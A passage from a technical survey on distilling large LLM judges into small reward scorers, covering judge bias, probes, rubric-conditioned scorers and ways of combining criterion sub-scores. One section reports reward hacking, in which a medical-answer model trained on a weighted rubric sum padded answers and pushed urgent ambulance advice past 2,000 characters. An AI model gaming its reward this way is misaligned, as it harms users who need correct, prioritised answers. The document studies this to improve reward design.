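That average can be written as $m(x) = q(x) + b(x)$, where $q$ is the score the answer deserves and $b$ is the judge's systematic error. Suppose a judge's scores for long answers have a standard deviation of 0.8 and are 0.3 points too high on average. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, from about 0.2 points in an average of 16 scores to 0.02 in an average of 1,600. The 0.3-point error remains however many labels the developer collects. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about human raters: neural networks tolerate a lot of random label error but learn errors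 that point in a consistent direction.

Cross-entropy and the ranked probability score are smallest when the student's probabilities match how often the judge gives each score level. Margin regression trains the student to predict the difference between the judge's average scores for two answers. If the judge is equally lenient towards both, the leniency cancels in the difference, but a preference for long answers doesn't cancel when one answer is longer.

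There are some practical consequences:

- A student can reach the judge's average only by pooling similar answers, since most answers have just one label. If it trains for so long that it memorises individual labels, it learns the noise too.
- Even a perfect student has some error when tested against single scores. With a standard deviation of 0.8, its mean squared error would be 0.64.
- A bias that depends on something the student can't see acts as noise. If the judge favours whichever answer comes first in a batch, and the order is random, the effect averages out.

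A probability-weighted score estimates $m(x)$ directly, so using it removes most of the noise from the judge's scores. *ALMA* (2024) reports that switching from whole-number ratings to probability-weighted scores improved its judge by 17 points on RewardBench, and *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that they usually beat the single most likely score. Neither result shows how much a student gains from training on them.

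Bias is harder to remove, but a developer can measure it. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines it as a change in the judge's expected score when an edit changes an answer's surface but not its content. A developer could therefore estimate the judge's length bias by padding a few hundred answers with empty phrases and averaging the change in their scores. Averaging several judges' scores reduces biases that only one of them has but leaves shared biases in place, as Liu and colleagues warn about their own method of combining two judges.

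### Probes on very few labels

The derivation assumes plenty of data and a student able to represent the judge's average. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested what a probe can learn with far less. Llama-3-8B answered questions from three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). DeepSeek-V3, the large judge, rated every answer from 1 to 5 on consistency with the question, logic, informativeness, fluency and factuality. The team recorded activations in four small models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) while the models read the same grading prompts. Their method, INSPECTOR, compresses each layer's activations to 50 numbers, ranks the layers by how well they predict the judge's scores, and trains a simple classifier on the best layer or the best few.

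Most of the ratings were very high, so the team discarded examples until all five scores were equally common. The largest of the 15 resulting datasets had only 710 examples. For fluency on GSM8K, 7,317 of the 7,513 answers scored 5 and only 17 scored 1, so the balanced set had 85 answers, 17 of them for testing.

A probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted the exact rating with an average F1 score of 53% over those 15 sets. The same model scored 18% when prompted to write a rating, slightly worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The probe averaged 81% at separating ratings of 4 and 5 from the rest, compared with 45% for a scorer that always answers "low". A small model's activations evidently contain information about quality that its written ratings don't reflect. Selecting training data with the probe gave results comparable to selecting it with DeepSeek-V3. A probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model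 has also supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

The comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing. A fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B averaged 20% on exact ratings, against 52% for a probe on the same model. At 20%, the fine-tuned model had learned essentially nothing, so the result is weak evidence about how the probe compares with successful fine-tuning. The test also had only 17 answers, so one more correct prediction moves accuracy by 6 points. Because the test was balanced, it doesn't measure how often the probe would raise false alarms on GSM8K's real mixture, where 97% of answers have perfect fluency.

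The probes also transferred badly between benchmarks. Li and colleagues trained the Qwen3-1.7B probe on GSM8K and tested it on MATH, then did the reverse. F1 fell to 10–28% for exact ratings. For telling high quality from low, it fell to 24–63%, compared with 72–93% when training and test answers came from the same benchmark. Li and colleagues call the high-or-low results comparable to the same-benchmark ones, but their figures don't support that.

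### A 3-billion-parameter student of GPT-4o

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a larger student, Qwen2.5-3B, using 10,000 instructions. Four models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o chose the better one in each sampled pair. The full method, RM-Distiller, adds three things to this plain preference training:

1. *Margin regression* replaces the Bradley-Terry loss, with GPT-4o scoring both answers from 1 to 10.
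2. *Edited pairs* isolate what makes an answer better. GPT-4o explains what is wrong with the rejected answer and fixes it with as few changes as possible. In one example, a rejected answer says that `L[0]` gives the last item of a Python list, and the edit changes only the 0 to −1. GPT-4o then scores the edited answer, knowing the original's score.
3. *Text prediction* keeps the student's original output layer and trains it to predict GPT-4o's own answers, so that the student doesn't lose its general knowledge of language.

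The table gives accuracy at picking the better of two answers, where guessing would score 50%. In the hard subset of RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, the better answer is written plainly and the worse one has more detail or formatting.

| Scorer | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.4% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted, no further training | 57.3% | 34.3% |
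| Student, plain preference training | 70.3% | 13.6% |
| Student, squared error on single scores | 74.5% | 17.1% |
| Student, margin regression | 72.7% | 19.0% |
| Student, margin regression and edited pairs | 76.8% | 34.6% |
| Student, full method | 79.5% | 32.2% |

On RewardBench, the full method closes about three quarters of the gap between plain preference training and GPT-4o, but the loss accounts for only a small part of that improvement. Squared error on single scores did slightly better than margin regression with GPT-4o as the teacher and slightly worse with Qwen3-14B (74.0% against 75.7%), so neither is clearly better. Both beat plain preference training with either teacher, which suggests that the judge's scores are worth keeping.

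A more serious problem is that all the scorers in the table do worse than guessing on the hard subset. Plain training also left the student far more biased toward style than either its teacher or the untrained model, although by the derivation above it should only copy its teacher's bias. This is probably because the better answer in the sampled pairs was usually also longer and better formatted, and a small model with 10,000 examples learned style first because it is easy to detect. The two answers in each edited pair look nearly the same, which removes this shortcut, and adding these pairs brings the largest improvement on the hard subset. Better pairs can also improve results there without a new loss. With an existing collection of carefully labelled pairs, filtered to those on which GPT-4o agreed with the labels, plain preference training scored 43.2% on the hard subset and the full method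 42.0%.

Some of the bias remains even with the full method. On a few dozen pairs that test for length bias, GPT-4o was right 44.1% of the time, the full-method student 17.7% and the plain student 5.9%. A developer who has checked the large judge for length bias therefore still needs to check the student.

With 1,000 instructions instead of 10,000, RM-Distiller still scored 76.1% on RewardBench, while plain training fell to 50.3%. But the main results are probably a little optimistic, because the paper compares settings on RewardBench itself. The weight it chose for text prediction scored 79.5%, while the neighbouring values scored 78.2% and 76.0%.

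Models trained on the student's scores seem to improve, but only modestly. In six reinforcement learning comparisons, RM-Distiller raised the trained model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark by 2 to 3 points over plain preference training. GPT-4o, the same model that had taught the student, judged those tests. Five human experts also rated replies to 1,000 customer-service requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.5 with RM-Distiller and 3.4 with plain training, a difference the paper describes as a large margin.

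### Matching answers to level descriptions

Both of those studies trained the student on a fixed standard of quality. *RubriX* instead uses 34,261 examples covering 2,284 criteria, so that the model learns to apply a rubric given in its input. About two thirds of the examples come from the Feedback Collection, a public dataset generated by GPT-4, and most of the rest come from a private set written by another language model. *RubriX* uses at most 25 examples per criterion from the public sources so that a few common criteria don't dominate. Training the adapters and the two small networks, 62.5 million parameters in all, took 2.8 hours on one graphics processor.

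The test used 6,749 judgments on criteria and level descriptions that never appeared in training. RubriX chose the correct level 75.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for Jev, a commercial *decision model* that returns probabilities over the permitted answers without writing text, and 49.8% for the original Qwen3-8B, prompted as a judge. RubriX was within one level 97.6% of the time. However, the test and training examples came from the same datasets, so RubriX had seen many rubrics in the same style and the other two may not have.

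RubriX did worse on eight sets of human-labelled judgments from other sources. Jev was more accurate on six of them, by 1.7 to 5.2 points on four, 11.6 points on news summaries and 14.1 points on a checklist for legal answers. Jev's rankings of answers were also closer to people's on average. On medical conversations, its correlation with human rankings was 0.44, against 0.32 for RubriX. On BiGGen, a benchmark with a separate rubric for each question, RubriX had a correlation of 0.43, while its base model, prompted without further training, had 0.53. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model much better at familiar rubrics and sometimes worse at unfamiliar ones. Part of the reason may be that the model never reads an answer and a level description together, so it can't check one against the other detail by detail.

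In return, a developer can compute the level embeddings once and store them. A judgment then takes about 28 milliseconds however long the rubric is. The measurements below are for rubrics with five levels:

| Judge | 10 tokens per level | 3,000 tokens per level |
|---|---|---|
| RubriX, stored levels | 28 ms | 28 ms |
| Jev (approximate network time subtracted) | 44 ms | 211 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 32 ms | 516 ms |

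The paper's headline speed-up of 18.8 times comes from the right-hand column, where each level description is several pages long. With descriptions of a few words, RubriX is only slightly faster than the prompted model. The tests also switched off prefix caching, which lets a prompted judge reuse its processing of text at the start of a prompt. Caching would probably make the judge somewhat faster if the rubric always came first in the prompt.

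RubriX is slower the first time it uses a rubric. Its first judgment took 423 milliseconds on the rubric with 3,000-token levels, and about 4 seconds on a rubric with 100 levels and 150,000 tokens. If each question has its own rubric, the average time per answer depends on how many answers share that rubric. With 16 answers per question, as in some reinforcement learning runs, the average for the 3,000-token levels would be about 53 milliseconds.

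### Choosing a design

With a few hundred labels, a probe is the cheapest option, but adapters may well be more accurate. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) trained both on the same 256 human labels, mostly on pairs of answers, for four judges and three benchmarks. The judges' own verdicts were right 55.0% of the time, probes 63.4% and adapters 72.4%. Fine-tuning every weight is riskier. With 3,349 labels, it lowered the accuracy of a 24-billion-parameter judge from 70.0% to 65.9%, while a probe with 41 parameters raised it to 75.3%. The fine-tuning used standard settings not adjusted for the task, so better settings might have improved the result.

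Probes also help less in some settings. Mukherjee and Sitaram found no gain from probing when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. That test doesn't settle much, because it used only 80 human scores per benchmark and neither the probes' scores nor the judges' own correlated with them at all. Their transfer results are clearer and agree with INSPECTOR's. Probes trained on the other benchmarks beat the judge's own verdict on only one of eight benchmarks. The few hundred labels therefore have to come from the same kind of answers that the probe will later score.

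Fine-tuning is the natural choice with thousands of labels or more, and RM-Distiller's results suggest spending part of the budget on closely matched pairs. Very large label sets can also be used to train only a head. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) fine-tunes a small encoder on a million examples by default, while the FineWeb team trained only a head on its 410,000 scores.

If the rubric might change, the scorer needs to read it. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this on students' short answers, with existing human grades as labels. One method, *pair matching*, reads the answer alongside one level description at a time, so a five-level rubric takes five passes. The paper's own method, *joint encoding*, puts the question, the answer and all the level descriptions into one text and scores each level from the activations at the end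 of its description. It is slightly slower than a fixed head and much faster than pair matching. Unlike RubriX, it lets the model read each description together with the answer, but the developer can't store the descriptions in advance. *Our Own Jev* (2026) uses a related design, in which a small trained head compares the model's activations at the point of decision with those for each option.

If the rubric stays the same, pair matching and joint encoding improve only slightly on a fixed head. With a 3-billion-parameter model on one English dataset, Sun and colleagues measured macro-F1 scores of 87.5% for a fixed head, 87.8% for pair matching and 88.9% for the best form of joint encoding. On new questions in a German dataset, the fixed head scored 2 to 5 points lower than the other methods. It couldn't handle another dataset because the number of levels varied between questions.

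In the harder test, models trained on English datasets, mostly with three levels, graded Portuguese answers on four levels. Pair matching scored 47.3% and ordinary joint encoding 34.8%. In joint encoding, each level description affects the activations for the ones after it, so the model can learn patterns specific to the layout of its training rubrics. Blocking that influence and starting every description at the same position number raised the score to 46.3%. A model trained on the Portuguese answers reached 70.7%, so a scorer that can accept a new rubric may still need new labels to apply it well.

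## Splitting the score into criteria and recombining it

A small scorer that returns several sub-scores usually needs to return an overall score too, because ranking answers or training a model requires a single number. The developer can compute the overall score from the sub-scores, or train a separate head to predict it alongside them. The sub-scores and their weights fully explain a computed overall score, but the sub-scores may explain little about one that a separate head predicts.

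### Computed and parallel totals

Suppose a rubric has four criteria, and a small scorer grades two answers to the same question:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Weighted difference, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.12 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.12 |
| Sourcing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Clarity | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |

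Answer A is right but leaves things out, while answer B is thorough but partly wrong. Their totals are the same for different reasons. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference between two computed totals as

$$r(A) - r(B) = \sum_j w_j\,\big[z_j(A) - z_j(B)\big]$$

where $z_j$ is the sub-score on criterion $j$ and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. Nothing is left over. A developer who cares more about correctness can change the weights to 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 without retraining anything. Answer A then scores 0.80 and answer B 0.73, and the gap of 0.07 is 0.15 for correctness minus 0.08 for completeness.

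A parallel head might instead return 0.81 for A and 0.70 for B, and the sub-scores in the table wouldn't explain why. If all the heads are linear, the unexplained part has a simple form. Let $\eta_j$ be the weights of the head for criterion $j$ and $\eta_0$ those of the overall head. Then

$$\eta_0 = \sum_j a_j \eta_j + u, \qquad r_0 = \sum_j a_j r_j + u^\top \phi$$

where $u$ is the part of $\eta_0$ that no combination of the other heads reproduces. The sub-scores account for the first term of $r_0$. The second can reflect anything in the activations $\phi$, such as the answer's length or tone. Four criterion heads cover at most four directions in a space of several thousand, so there is plenty of room for $u$. It could still be small, but the developer has to test that.

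The argument for a parallel head is accuracy. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, compared the designs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text. GPT-4o rated each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness and chose how much weight each should have for that query. The table shows how often the reward models scored the better answer higher, for pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least two points:

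| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall head only | – | – | 79.1% |
| Overall score computed from frozen sub-scores | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Overall head beside the sub-scores | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The parallel design's lead of 10.8 points is probably misleading. The correct weights varied with the query, but the small network that computed the total received only the two sub-scores. Even with perfect sub-scores, it couldn't give safety more weight when the query required it. The parallel head had access to the query. The parallel model's parts were also trained together, while the computed model was trained in two stages, but this seems to matter less, since the two designs' sub-scores differed by only 2.0 and 4.7 points. A fairer test would have computed the total with weights that depend on the query.

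Training an overall head can be useful even if the developer never uses its output. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an overall head on preference pairs and several criterion heads on ratings, all on the same network. With Mistral 7B and 40,000 preference pairs, the plain average of the criterion heads scored 79.9% on RewardBench, compared with 66.0% for a model trained on the ratings alone. The overall head also improved, from 64.2% to 71.0% in a test with the smaller Gemma 2B. A developer can therefore train both kinds of head, discard the overall one, and use the average of the criterion scores as the total, so that each criterion's contribution is known exactly.

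Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average sub-score: $r_{\text{avg}} \ge c\,r_0 - \varepsilon$ for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. This bound is weak. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, two answers with overall scores of 4 and 2 are guaranteed averages of at least 1 and 0, so the second answer could still have the higher average. The theorem also doesn't show which criterion raised or lowered the overall score.

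### Fixed weights

The simplest way to compute a total from the criteria is to use the same weights for every question. *IntelliAsk* (2026), a system for generating research questions, freezes a 20-billion-parameter language model, trains one head per criterion on human ratings, and adds the predicted levels.

A criterion's effective weight can differ from the weight the developer assigned. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *gain* $\Delta_j$ as its average score on answers that meet the criterion minus its average score on answers that don't. The effective weight is $w_j \Delta_j$, where $w_j$ is the assigned weight. Suppose correctness has an assigned weight of 0.4 and clarity 0.1. If the scorer averages 0.8 on correct answers and 0.5 on incorrect ones, but 0.9 on clear answers and 0.1 on unclear ones, the gains are 0.3 and 0.8.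 The effective weights are then 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so correctness counts 1.5 times as much as clarity instead of the intended four times.

Fan and colleagues tried to fix this by using the correct labels to rescale Mistral-7B's sub-scores so that every gain equalled 1, but the rankings got worse. The share of answer groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This is partly because rescaling magnifies errors. With a gain of 0.3, an error of 0.1 in correctness becomes 0.33. They had more success when they capped how far any one criterion can separate two answers, setting the cap from the scores in the current group.

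Converting each score to a yes or no lowered the result much more, from 75.3% to 31.4%. This exaggerates the harm, since the measure counts ties as errors and yes/no verdicts produce many ties. Still, if the small scorer returns probabilities, there is little reason to round them before adding them up.

### How much noise averaging removes

Adding up sub-scores also cancels some of their random errors. Suppose each of $m$ sub-scores has an error with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, which makes their covariance $\rho\tau^2$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, counting each pair in both orders, and taking an average divides everything by $m^2$:

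$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e_j\Big) = \frac{m\tau^2 + m(m-1)\rho\tau^2}{m^2} = \tau^2\left[\frac{1}{m} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big)\rho\right]$$

The first term shrinks as the developer adds criteria, but the second approaches $\rho\tau^2$. This is the same limit that makes 20 overlapping criteria worth only a few independent ones. If a single sub-score has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.20, the average has these:

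| Number of criteria | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

With a correlation of 0.6, four criteria already achieve most of the possible reduction, and even that is small.

Unequal weights reduce the benefit further. For weights that add up to 1, the same derivation gives

$$\operatorname{Var} = \tau^2\Big[\sum_j w_j^2 + \Big(1 - \sum_j w_j^2\Big)\rho\Big]$$

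For weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.34, so if the criteria's errors are uncorrelated, combining the four reduces noise about as much as combining three equally weighted criteria. If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.3, the total has a typical error of 0.15. Suppose the true totals of answers A and B are 0.80 and 0.73, and that the errors are normally distributed and independent between the answers. The scorer would rank A first about 63% of the time, or 66% if the criteria were uncorrelated. A gap of 0.07 is therefore weak evidence about which answer in a single pair is better, though an average gap of that size over many pairs could matter.

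Bhattarai and colleagues derive the version with independent errors and warn that correlated errors don't average away. In a small scorer, some correlation is likely because all the heads use the same activations. If the network misreads a technical term, its scores for correctness, completeness and sourcing could all be wrong. Large judges also make correlated errors across criteria, and a small model trained on their scores learns the consistent ones.

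### Learning the weights from human preferences

Instead of choosing the weights, a developer can work out which ones best predict people's choices. An early example is Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. They prompted a language model to score each answer on 13 features, including factuality, readability, detail and repetitiveness, and added the answer's length. They then fitted a logistic regression to human comparisons:

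$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j\,\big[z_j(A) - z_j(B)\big]\Big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features as the score. Training learns only the weights $\lambda_j$, one per feature. Suppose the learned weights for the four criteria in the running example are 5, 2, 2 and 1. Answer A leads by 0.3 on correctness and trails by 0.4 on completeness, so the weighted sum of the differences is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and the predicted probability that people prefer A is 67%.

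The main tests used *best-of-n* selection, in which one model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As $n$ grows, the reward model is more likely to pick an answer it overrates. Go and colleagues trained two copies of each reward model on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, picked answers with the first copy and rescored them with the second. As $n$ rose to 256, the two copies' scores drifted apart for an ordinary reward model but stayed close for the compositional models. About 500 comparisons were enough to make the compositional models consistent.

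Consistency doesn't show that a reward model is right, since one that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. A second test therefore used a separate reward model, trained on a larger and more varied dataset, as a stand-in for human judgment. That model labelled the training data and then rescored the answers that the tested models chose. The compositional models overrated their chosen answers less than the ordinary one did.

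In a third test, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and Claude 2 compared that answer with a random one from the same set. The table shows how often the picked answer won:

| Reward model | Assistant conversations | Forum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, features from GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Compositional, features from Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary, fine-tuned from Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |

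The last two rows use the same 3-billion-parameter model, so the first column is good evidence for splitting the score, at least with 20,000 or fewer comparisons. On forum questions, the 1.6-point difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. Go and colleagues also ran the GPT-3.5 version only once and did no human evaluation.

The fitted weights can be hard to interpret. In the GPT-3.5 version, the largest weight was on "helpfulness", which is close to an overall rating and so explains little. In the Flan-T5 version, the largest was a positive weight on "fail-to-consider-context". Good answers in the paper's GPT-3.5 examples score higher on this feature than bad ones, so a high score apparently means that the answer did consider context. The features also overlap, so the regression can shift weight from one to another with little change in its predictions.

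### Weights that depend on the question

Different questions need different weights, since a request for a drug dose calls for correctness and a request for gift ideas calls for variety. Changing the weights can also change which answer wins. Answer A beats answer B under the correctness-heavy weights, but with weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which favour completeness, A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.79.

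The reward model ArmoRM learns to choose the weights from the question. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it in four steps:

1. They took an existing Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B, froze it, and trained a probe on its activations to predict 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from eight datasets.
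2. They corrected every rating for verbosity by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity rating: $r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}}$. They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback data.
3. They added a *gate*, a small network that reads only the prompt's activations and returns 19 weights $g_i$, none of them negative, which add up to 1.
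4. They trained the gate on ten sets of preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The overall score is $R = \sum_i g_i(x)\,r_i'$.

Suppose answers A and B have verbosity ratings of 0.3 and 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 0.25 for completeness and zero for the other criteria. The correction lowers completeness from 0.5 to 0.425 for A and from 0.9 to 0.7 for B. With the original weights, the overall scores, which were tied at 0.76, become 0.74 for A and 0.70 for B. The correction penalises useful detail as well as padding. Because it removes the correlation on one dataset, it may also be too strong or too weak on another.

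ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its activations, 84.2% for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, and 89.3% for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. It beat the Bradley-Terry model by 11.7 points on the benchmark's harder chat questions. These figures don't isolate the gate's contribution, because ArmoRM also learned from a lot of extra data and the comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights.

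ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench when it was released, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). By September 2025 it had fallen to 24th, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). A model of the same size from the developer Skywork, which returns only one number, ranked 11th. Zhang and colleagues matched ArmoRM's accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter model that used a similar gate but only 20,000 rated answers, compared with ArmoRM's 585,000. They took their preference pairs from a Skywork collection that its creators curated for high scores on existing benchmarks, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025). Good preference data may therefore matter more than the number of ratings or the way the score is split. Scores on the newer RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on the original, so 89% no longer marks an especially strong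 reward model.

ArmoRM computes its total from 19 corrected ratings and their weights, so these account for the whole difference in total between two answers to the same prompt. But the weights change from prompt to prompt, and the gate's output includes no explanation for them. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the inner workings of reward models, therefore doesn't reduce the gated model to a single scoring direction.

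### Concept bottlenecks and buying labels

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) points out other weaknesses in ArmoRM. Some of its 19 ratings repeat each other, each dataset supplies only some of them, and nobody had checked the accuracy of the individual ratings.

Their own design is a *concept bottleneck*. One network predicts ten sub-scores from the prompt and the answer, another predicts weights from the prompt alone, and the overall score is the weighted sum. Information about the answer can therefore affect the overall score only through the sub-scores. Some training labels mark which of two answers people would prefer overall, and others mark which is better on a single criterion. GPT-4o supplied the criterion labels in their experiments.

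Labelling every pair on all ten criteria would be expensive, so the method chooses which labels to buy. Each candidate purchase is one criterion for one pair of answers, such as "is A or B more complete?" The method estimates how much each label would reduce the model's uncertainty and buys the most informative ones, retrains, and repeats. Let $p$ be the model's predicted probability that A is better, which varies between plausible versions of the model. The *expected information gain* is

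$$H\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big], \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which could never give a positive gain.) Suppose two versions of the model both put $p$ at 0.5. Each term is then 1 bit, so the gain is zero. A label wouldn't favour either version, because both make the same prediction. If one version puts $p$ at 0.1 and the other at 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but each version's uncertainty is only 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, because a label would show which version is closer to the truth.

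On UltraFeedback, this rule improved the accuracy of the sub-scores faster than choosing labels at random, but choosing the sub-scores with the highest variance did not. Accuracy on overall preferences was about the same with every rule, so better sub-scores made the model easier to inspect without making its total score more accurate. Extra criterion labels also didn't help when the activations came from newer language models, which had probably seen UltraFeedback in training.

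The same rule could save money when a large judge is billed per verdict. Even a bottleneck doesn't guarantee that sub-scores measure what their names suggest, because the preference labels also shape them. The "completeness" score, for example, may come to partly measure other qualities people like.

### Gates, groups and graphs

In any weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. Answer B's thoroughness can offset its errors, which may be acceptable for a travel guide but not for medical advice.

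A *gate* on a criterion prevents this by withholding credit when the answer fails that criterion. Unlike ArmoRM's gate, it is a fixed rule. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, failing any mandatory criterion sets the whole score to zero. Similarly, in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a program that controls a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however close the finished part is to the target shape. If the rubric in the running example required at least 0.7 for correctness, answer A would keep its 0.76 and answer B would score zero.

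*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule. The reward is zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on one essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on two of them. If correctness and completeness were both essential, answers A and B would both get zero. A small scorer that returns probabilities almost never gives exactly 1, so nearly every answer would fail unless the developer treated anything above, say, 0.9 as a pass.

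Gates also magnify a scorer's mistakes. If a scorer wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that answers meet, and its mistakes are independent, then with four mandatory criteria about 19% of perfect answers would get a zero (1 − 0.95⁴). Hard gates therefore suit reliable checks, such as the collision test, better than a small scorer's estimates.

The case against plain sums is strongest in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained can learn to earn the easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions and varied how the reward combined the criteria. The table shows two scores from a large judge: *coverage*, on detailed criteria like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, on doctors' criteria that were never used in training.

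| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, credit only for a full group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating for the same rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, the model learned to write answers four times as long. In one case, advice to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. Tests on the untrained model's answers showed why. Mentioning an extra rubric item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

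Grouping helped, but strictness doesn't seem to be the reason, because partial credit for each group did about as well (36.3), as did a single rating of the whole rubric. None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. The harm from sums also depends on the task. Training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points in creative and professional writing, but for medical answers the most transparent total was also the easiest to exploit.

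A *dependency graph* is a softer alternative to a gate. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model mark which criteria in a rubric depend on others. For example, credit for using evidence should depend on getting the facts right. If $p_i$ is the original sub-score on criterion $i$, the adjusted one is

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big[q_j + (1 - q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big]$$

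where the product runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if the answer fails criterion $j$: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if criterion $i$ applies only when $j$ holds.

Suppose correctness is a strong prerequisite for completeness. Answer A's completeness score is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.46. Answer B's is multiplied by 0.68, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.61. The totals become 0.75 for A and 0.67 for B. B loses more than A but doesn't drop to zero.

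Lv and colleagues used this reward to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on medical, writing and legal tasks. The average benchmark scores were 73.3 with the graph, 66.5 with a plain sum and about 64 with hard gates on the same dependencies. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the graph-trained model in 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Randomly rewired graphs did slightly worse than a plain sum, so the specific dependencies seem to matter. People who audited 180 dependencies judged 92% valid, but they didn't look for missing ones.

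Over half of the improvement is possible without a graph. When Lv and colleagues wrote the same conditions into the text of each criterion and used a plain sum, the average score was 70.2. To use this method for a small scorer, the developer would need to rewrite the criteria before the large judge grades the training answers. A graph works on the finished sub-scores, so the developer can add one later without buying new labels.

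## Testing whether the sub-scores explain the total

Suppose a small scorer gives an answer 0.5 for completeness and 0.9 on every other criterion. A reader will probably conclude that the answer leaves something out, that this lowered its overall score, and that adding the missing material would raise the completeness score without changing the others. If the overall score is a weighted sum, the low completeness score certainly lowered it. But that score may also reflect length, tone or a general impression of quality, in which case the answer may not be missing anything. A developer should check the large judge's scores for these influences first, since the small scorer will copy them.

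### Regressing the total on the sub-scores

A large judge often gives sub-scores and its own overall score in the same reply. If the overall score follows from the sub-scores, a linear regression should predict it:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

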